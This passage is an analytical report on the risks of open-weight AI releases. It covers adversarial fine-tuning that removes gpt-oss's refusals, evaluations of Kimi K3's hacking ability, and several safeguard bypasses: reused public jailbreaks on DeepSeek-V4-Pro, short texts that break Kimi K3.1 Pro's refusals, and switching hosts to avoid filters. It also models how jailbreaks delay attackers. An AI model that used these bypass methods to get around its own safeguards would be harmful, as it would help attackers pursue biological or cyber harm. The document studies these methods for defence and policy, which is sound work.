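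### What the extra training achieved

The table gives the main biology scores. OpenAI derived the expert figures from the answers of scientists with doctorates, but its method varied by test.

| Test | gpt-oss before the attack | gpt-oss after it | o3 without refusals | Best other open-weight model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.6% (Kimi K2) | 80% |
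| Long questions on biological threats | 0% (refused) | 71.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% (Qwen3) | About 20% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 26.5% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% (R1) | 54% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% (R1) | 36.4% |

The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all four tests. (On the first, the paper's chart shows it 1.2 points behind, but the text says it was one point ahead.) It led the other open-weight models most clearly on unpublished lab procedures, where even the unmodified version did significantly better than they did. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

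Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, emphasizes the first half of that conclusion. He cites the result as a sign of how dangerous open-weight models are becoming, and notes that the best models came within five points of the expert estimate for hands-on knowledge.

Most of the improvement came from the cheap part of the attack. On the long questions, removing the refusals raised the score from 0% to 62.5%, and the rest of the attack added nine points. On hands-on knowledge, the model with its refusals removed scored 67.0% without a web browser and 75.4% with one, and the specialist biology training added 0.3 points. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could therefore have obtained nearly the same scores.

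The extra training made no clear difference to hacking ability. The specialised copy finished three points behind o3 on professional-level challenges, and none of the models got through any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

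METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High (METR, 2025). According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on every biology test except the one on finding errors in published lab procedures, so a great deal depended on that one test out of four. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the limit gpt-oss was.

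### Counting only the added harm

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models applies an argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out in general form. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If H stands for expected harm and B for the benefits of openness, a release is worthwhile when

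B > H(with the release) − H(without it)

With open weights, outside researchers can examine a model and repeat each other's experiments on it. Companies can adapt it and keep confidential data on their own machines. Open weights also increase competition and give more people a say in what a model should refuse. Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these benefits. For instance, some research also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

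*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing marginal, or added, risk. An analyst specifies the threat, identifies the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked studies of seven kinds of misuse against this list and found that most had not clearly assessed the marginal risk.

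OpenAI's test supplies some of the missing evidence, but it measures capability, and estimating harm from capability takes much more information. The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* nonetheless concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. Exam scores alone can't establish that, because they don't show how many people would misuse the model or what would stop them.

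Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, needs a machine with several processors. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter and that they did not account for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, an effect that comparing scores leaves out.

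The test was also biased in the opposite direction, making gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. OpenAI did not retrain rival open-weight models or give them a browser, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

### Small steps that add up

The trouble with counting only added harm is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers take turns publishing open-weight models, and each scores two points higher on a hazardous test than the best one before it (an invented figure). Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. After 15 releases, open-weight models have gained 30 points. If H₀ is the harm expected before the first release and Hₙ the harm expected after the last, the marginal harms are

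(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀

The middle terms cancel, so the small steps add up to the whole increase. A rule that allows every small step doesn't limit the total, and no single developer is responsible for the total.

OpenAI began testing with R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through. On hands-on knowledge, the retrained gpt-oss led R1 by 7.0 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1, so its marginal risk on that test fell even though the model was no less capable. The lead over R1 came from the browser. Without one, the stripped gpt-oss scored 1.7 points below R1.

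The most direct remedy is a ceiling on absolute capability, and OpenAI used its High level as one when testing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open-weight models to High without any single large jump. Tse and colleagues would set a lower ceiling for open weights than for closed models, since monitoring and account bans by the provider reduce some of the risk from closed models.

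But a ceiling binds only the developers who accept it. Once any developer publishes a model above it, the others can again argue that their own releases add little, and they may be right about each release on its own. A ceiling also works only if developers can tell whether a model is above it. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

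Another reply is that defences also improve. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as society adapts, and Tse and colleagues treat society's resilience as part of the threshold, so a model too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable later. Open-weight models can speed this up by giving defenders tools they can run and modify themselves. This is a good answer where defences do keep pace, but each danger needs its own evidence, because faster software patching doesn't protect anyone from a biological virus.

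Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as judging each release. The review is necessary because they would require only simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier rises, a model that qualifies for simplified evaluation could be more dangerous than anything available in 2025, and only their fixed limits on dangerous capabilities would catch it.

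### How long the result holds

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says, "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button". OpenAI's test measured what its own staff could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025, but the weights will be available for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Adding a browser raised the score on hands-on knowledge by 8.4 points, which shows how much can depend on tools outside the weights. Better search tools, or software that divides a job among several models, could add more. Wallace and colleagues say they may also have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their training data was small and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. METR notes that the assumed attacker also excludes better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes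 and then publishes the new weights.

Computing also gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as assumed earlier, an attack that cost $5 million in 2025 would cost about $1.8 million in 2028. Cheaper computing may matter less for gpt-oss than better tools and methods, because extra computation did little in OpenAI's tests. Having the model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its biology scores.

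OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stays below High therefore becomes less certain as methods improve, while its finding that the model adds little to other open-weight models is more likely to hold as newer models overtake it. Closed models improved even faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Because these are different models, the increase does not show what capabilities anyone could get from gpt-oss, but outsiders may learn some of the training methods behind the increase.

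Because nobody can reverse a release, waiting for more evidence has value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model now brings benefits worth 10, but there is a 5% chance that later methods will make it do harm worth 100. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8, but if a year is enough to reveal the danger, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6.

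Suppose that rival open-weight models would cause 90 of the 100 units of harm anyway. The release then adds only 10, so releasing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5, and waiting is the worse choice. The case for caution therefore depends heavily on how much harm rival models would cause anyway, and also on whether a year's delay would reveal anything. A closed service avoids most of this dilemma because its developer can launch at once and withdraw the model if the danger appears.

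Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in training methods, tools or the form of release. If a new test shows that a published model is too dangerous, the only remedies left are outside the model, such as stricter screening of DNA orders. Testing is still better than waiting for a disaster. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that people may discover a model's dangers only after someone has misused it.

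### Tests of later models

Few developers, if any, have publicly followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Hadley knew of none either in July 2026. Developers may run such tests privately, but then outsiders cannot check the attacker's assumed budget, the choice of rival models or the threshold, all of which the gpt-oss result depends on.

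Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, now call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. Their account of Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 does not mention fine-tuning attacks.

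## The release of Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3 model online on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. For the eleven days in between, K3 was a closed model that Moonshot could still have changed or withheld.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own tests generally placed K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that such shortages make open weights more attractive to Chinese developers. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, but once the weights are public, other companies with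 plenty of chips can serve the model. Chan expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3, which would make it available to people who cannot run it themselves.

### The joint evaluation

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the model's weights did. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The two organizations tested K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used to measure how far open-weight models lag. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to get as far as it can toward taking control of the program.

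| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not given as a number |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the table compares ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack, so the cost of breaking them for hacking was zero. For an ordinary attacker, the gap between K3 and the closed models is smaller than in the table, because K3 would attempt the whole job, while the classifiers on the public versions of the closed models would block much of it.

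One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, did not penalise noisy behaviour, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as it had promised.

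### What it costs to run K3

Although K3 is huge, it uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The main obstacle to running it is therefore memory, since all the weights have to be loaded even though most are idle at any moment. SemiAnalysis lists a compressed format with four bits, or half a byte, per weight:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

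An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the eight-chip machine that Hadetskyi and colleagues used to edit Kimi K2 would be too small for K3. Two such machines would hold K3 and leave room for its working memory. At $3 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, $1,152 a day or about $420,000 a year. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, also notes that serving the model at scale takes substantial hardware.

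Most users don't need to rent the machines, because a host spreads the cost of the machines over many customers and charges by the token. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for input the model had already processed, and $15 per million for output. The institutes allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at the 32-step attack. An agent rereads its history at every step, so most of those tokens would be repeated input. If 95 million are repeated input, 4 million are new input and 1 million are output, an attempt costs $28.50 + $12 + $15 = $55.50. At K3's observed success rate of one in ten, a complete attack would take ten attempts on average and cost $555. A human expert's 20 hours would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour.

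Hosts also differ in what they filter. For a small independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research used K3 on Moonshot's service, which had a filter active, and through another company that served the official weights without one. A customer could therefore avoid Moonshot's filter by switching hosts, without needing a jailbreak or hardware of their own.

Hardware is still a barrier for anyone who wants to keep requests private. A host that serves the model can read and log what customers send, even if it doesn't filter. An attacker who runs K3 on machines he controls avoids that, but he pays for all 16 chips even when they are idle, and he has to know how to run a model across two machines.

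### K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

In late October, Moonshot announced an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish its weights by November 4. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that the company had tried to make the model worse at hacking. Another copy of the story, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

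*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's announcement in detail. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

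Moonshot measured the effect of the removal by comparing the model with a version trained without it. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take full control. The first column below gives Moonshot's figures, as reported by Maier and Constantin.

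| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Implied average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed | 81.0% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 1.8 |

The last column converts the scores into the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, all three fail with probability (1 − p)³, so a score of s implies p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3) and an average of 1/p attempts per success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these numbers are rough. They suggest that removing the data raised the number of attempts per success by about 28%, while the rest of the upgrade had cut it by more than three quarters. Someone who switches from K3 to the filtered K3.1 Pro needs less than a third as many attempts.

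Few attackers would bother to put the removed material back, because they could regain at most 9.5 percentage points. Maier still values the comparison because developers rarely publish scores both with and without such a measure, and suggests that other developers could be asked to do so.

Moonshot's scores are not comparable with those on ExploitBench. K3 took full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the institutes' 41, probably because a browser engine is a harder target and Moonshot supplied hints. An 81% score on Moonshot's test doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can break into four out of five systems.

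Moonshot defends the release with an argument from marginal risk, comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But classifiers and account bans restrict the public's use of those models for hacking, so open weights that only matched them would still make attacks easier. The comparison with V4.1-Flash supports Moonshot's case better, because DeepSeek's model is also open and scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

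The company may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week before the announcement, China proposed draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws.

### Refusals in K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they used the same short text with every request, it gave harmful help up to 99.4% of the time.

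The method relies on a kind of control over the model that anyone running the weights has, but that a hosting company can choose not to offer. A host could therefore block this particular attack without changing the model.

FAR.AI had found much the same in DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first sent the model direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, all of which it refused. They then tried three simple attacks. In the table, the researchers' time is priced at $100 an hour.

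| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Price of that time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, unchanged | 15 minutes | $25 | 100% |
| First new attack | 45 minutes | $75 | 99.6% |
| Second new attack | 150 minutes | $250 | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so an attacker would pay almost no jailbreak tax.

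Someone had written the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media. DeepSeek could have found the problem by trying known jailbreaks on its new model before release, which would have taken a few hours at most. Struppek and colleagues treat a reusable jailbreak as a danger inherent to open-weight releases. Their test doesn't quite show that, because they ran it through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have added a classifier at any time. A closed model with equally little protection would have failed in the same way, but with open weights the failure is permanent.

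Neither result required retraining or editing the model. Editing a model of K3's size takes scarce hardware and skill, but anyone can freely copy a text that bypasses its safeguards on every request and use it through any host that doesn't screen for it.

### The withdrawal of two closed models

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can cut off public access to a closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

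On June 12, the government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Over the next two weeks, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned on July 1. At first, only a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos.

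Had Anthropic published the weights on June 9, neither the order nor the new classifier could have reached the copies already downloaded.

The withdrawal disrupted legitimate work, however, and may have achieved little. All of Fable's users lost access for 19 days, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the software flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing the incident down. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company's dispute with the White House over the seriousness of the weakness led to the controls. But if Anthropic's tests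 are right, an attacker could have had the same help from another model during those 19 days.

A recall therefore protects the public most while no other model has the withdrawn ability. For hacking, that period would typically last four to seven months, the lag AISI estimates.

The same power worries customers, who can lose a tool overnight for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it through June.

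### The open letter

On July 24, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open weights too early. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Simon Willison thought the signatories' concern was reasonable after the withdrawal of Fable. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the immediate trigger was K3, because the Chinese open-weight model had come close to the American frontier and officials were considering how to respond.

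By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. EleutherAI, which took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, also signed.

The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, factories and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep control of their data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

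Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies to promote open models as tools for defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the alliance's argument that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced AI themselves are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most". The signatories could point to a breach that month at Hugging Face, which turned to open models after closed ones refused to help.

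That example is strong evidence that the safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders in an emergency. Developers can reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, as OpenAI does with Daybreak and Anthropic with Mythos, but an unapproved company that has just been broken into can't wait for approval. The example is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of more capable models, because existing open models were good enough for the job. A stronger open-weight model also reaches attackers on the same day as defenders, so the case for releasing it depends on defenders gaining more from it than attackers do.

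Axios notes that companies' positions tend to follow their sources of income. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else has. OpenAI's and Google's signatures fit this pattern less well, because cheap open models put pressure on their prices too.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. In Anthropic's reply of July 27, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely attackers.

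Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

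The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where it is strongest. A model that finds a flaw can help the software's owner repair it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Moonshot makes a similar point about old programs that nobody has time to inspect. The argument doesn't apply to a biological virus, because people cannot install a vaccine as they install an update. Amodei's example, in turn, is of little help in judging whether K3's hacking skills do more harm than good. An open-weight model could pass a sensible test for one of these dangers and fail it for the other.

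Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and using the results to judge whether open weights pose an added risk that developers can't reduce. He thought the testing would have to be global and include China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales and on industrial-scale distillation. The signatories defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

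Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm that reviewed Anthropic's position, found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. The firm recommended basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone, which is close to what Amodei proposed.

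### Tests before release

The removal test that Hadley proposes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) would be most useful if it also measured what the model can do once its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

Moonshot's release process leaves time for outside checks. It served K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights and planned a similar interval for K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes published their first results on K3 during K3's eleven days. FAR.AI published its results on K3.1 Pro on November 9, five days after Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, by which time a warning might have been too late.

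Outsiders can't run a removal test during such an interval, though, because the test requires the weights or at least permission to fine-tune. Even ordinary testing can be difficult. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their evaluations on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. A rule requiring independent removal tests would have to give testers secure access to the weights or have them supervise the developer's attempts. It would also need to set consequences for a bad result, since Moonshot was free to release K3 whatever the institutes found.

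### Duties on hosting companies

A government could also require sites that distribute model files to take down models stripped of their safeguards, but this achieves little once there are copies elsewhere. Companies that run models for customers have more control. A government could require them to screen requests, keep logs, check who their customers are, and withhold forms of access that make jailbreaks easy.

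Such duties would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and hardly matter for models small enough to run on a laptop. On the assumptions above, one attempt at the simulated network attack costs $55.50 through a host. If every host screened out such work, an attacker would have to rent 16 chips, which costs about 21 times as much for a day. Ten attempts in that day would cost $115 each, about twice the host's price. The duty would therefore do more to stop casual users than organised groups, which could also look for a host in a country without the rule.

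Developers could try to impose similar duties by contract. Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026), and a licence could in principle require commercial hosts to run a filter. That requirement would bind established companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but someone planning a crime would ignore it.

Strict duties on hosts would also remove part of what security defenders value in open weights. If every host ran the same filters as the closed providers, a security team that Claude had refused would also be refused by a hosted K3. The team could still run K3 itself on rented machines if it had the expertise and could pay $48 an hour.

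## From attack cost to risk and a defence budget

A developer who knows that a break takes seven hours or costs $58 still doesn't know how much harm to expect or how much to spend on preventing it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the missing steps for a closed model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

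### From red-team hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). For each red-teamer, a curve then shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but doesn't ban them during the test because that would waste their time. It then adds the time a real attacker would lose getting a new account, which a separate red team measures by trying to get past the identity checks. This counts bans as another delay, whereas FAR.AI's prices leave them out.

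The next step converts delay into harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year and D the average damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how long attackers are willing to persist, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

The developer needs p(t) for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. Threat experts estimate the first two. The red-team results give the third. If an attacker needs r requests, makes Q a day, and loses E(r) days to the safeguards, then

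p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because some attackers give up during the extra days.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage, and that anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success.

| | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected harm per year |
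|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 300 | 5% | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 50% | $50 million |
| Assistant whose safeguards cost 90 days | 150 | 20% | $20 million |

The safeguards cut the harm that the assistant adds from $45 million to $15 million. The value of further delay depends on the attackers who remain. If everyone who would persist for 150 days would also persist for 250, another 100 days of delay would prevent no further harm.

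The formula can also overstate the benefit of safeguards, because it assumes that novices keep asking the assistant however long it takes. If getting past the safeguards took 400 days, the formula would give a harm below $5 million, but a sensible attacker would ignore the assistant and finish in 300 days. A developer shouldn't credit safeguards with reducing harm below what it would be without the assistant.

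A universal jailbreak makes E(r) much smaller. AISI's expert needed about seven hours to find one for a well-defended model, and if it keeps working, the attacker loses only those seven hours in a project of several months. The imaginary developer therefore updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has discovered. An attacker who had to find a new jailbreak every day for 60 days, at seven hours each, would lose 420 hours, or more than 52 eight-hour working days. Nearly all of that delay comes from the daily updates. The estimate assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak and that each new one is as hard to find as the last.

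The weakest inputs are the number of attackers and their persistence, which the developer must estimate using expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend pessimistic estimates, but warn that too much pessimism could burden companies with false alarms. A tenfold error in the number of attempts changes every dollar figure in the table tenfold, but the safeguards still remove two thirds of the added harm.

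### How quickly the developer must respond

Many more people attack a model after its release, so the hypothetical developer's red team keeps working. It searches public forums for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Whether a month is quick enough to close a jailbreak depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. If someone can use the jailbreak to do large-scale damage in a few days, a month is too slow. If an attempt takes months, most people who start when the jailbreak appears will still be working when the developer closes it.

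Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk began to rise quickly, as attempts already under way sped up and new ones began, but it took three months to pass the threshold. A one-month response would therefore leave a comfortable margin, though the parameters were only examples. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract additional attackers, but news of a working method might well attract them.

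They leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem, and many cyberattacks are of this kind. The simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts would take a human expert about 20 hours. A provider that took a month to respond to such misuse would be far too late.

### The share of time exposed

If an attacker takes S days to find a break, the provider takes another P days to notice and patch it, and the attacker then starts again, the service is exposed for a share P/(S + P) of the time. With 30 days to find a break and 3 to notice and patch it, that share is 3/33, or about 9%.

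Downloaded weights stay exposed from the first break onward. The table uses invented times for both.

| Days to find a break, days to patch | Closed service, long-run exposure | Open weights, first year | Open weights, first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 3 | 9.1% | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| 60, 3 | 4.8% | 83.6% | 96.7% |
| 30, 1.5 | 4.8% | 91.8% | 98.4% |

On the closed service, doubling the search time helps exactly as much as halving the patching time. With open weights, faster patching does nothing, and a longer search only postpones permanent exposure. The extra 30 days may still be useful if defenders use them to prepare.

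Both improvements to the closed service leave it open to the attacker for about 17 days a year, but they divide that time differently. With the harder search, the service is open about six times a year for three days each. With the faster patch, it is open about twelve times for a day and a half each. The faster patch therefore prevents an attack that needs two uninterrupted days, while the harder search does not. Someone on a project of several months, who can stop and resume, cares mostly about the total.

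These figures are for one attacker. If ten people searched independently, each with the same small chance of success every day and an average search of 30 days, the first break would come after about three days on average. With ten attackers, somebody would have access roughly half the time.

Repairs can be slow in practice. AISI's expert needed about one working day to break the well-defended model in 2025, and Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. A service that took one day to break and 14 days to repair would be exposed for 14 days out of every 15, or 93% of the time. This figure is only rough because the two times come from different models. A provider can also end the exposure at once by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable.

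### Gordon and Loeb's model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and L the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise

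[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb examined two classes of functions:

S₁(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S₂(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is, and β is at least 1. For both classes, they proved that the best amount to spend is always below vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss without extra security.

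With α = 0.00001 and β = 1 in S₁, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, and another $200,000 halves it again. If an attack is sure to succeed without any spending (v = 1) and L is $400,000, the company should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If v is 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company should spend $41,421, or 20.7% of it.

Under S₂, some information isn't worth protecting because it is too vulnerable. With the same α and L, the company should spend nothing extra if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Refusals in a small open-weight model may also be too vulnerable to be worth protecting, since almost anyone who tries can remove them. If so, a developer would do better to spend the money on removing dangerous training data, or on finding out what the model can do without refusals.

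*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a paper from October 2026, applies the 37% limit directly to controls on AI agents. It advises that the budget should not exceed a third of the expected harm, and calls anything more "over-insuring". Gordon and Loeb, however, proved the limit only for two classes of functions, assumed that new security measures have no fixed costs, and left open whether the limit holds in general. They also said that their model was not meant for losses that could be catastrophic, the kind that safeguards against biological weapons are supposed to prevent.

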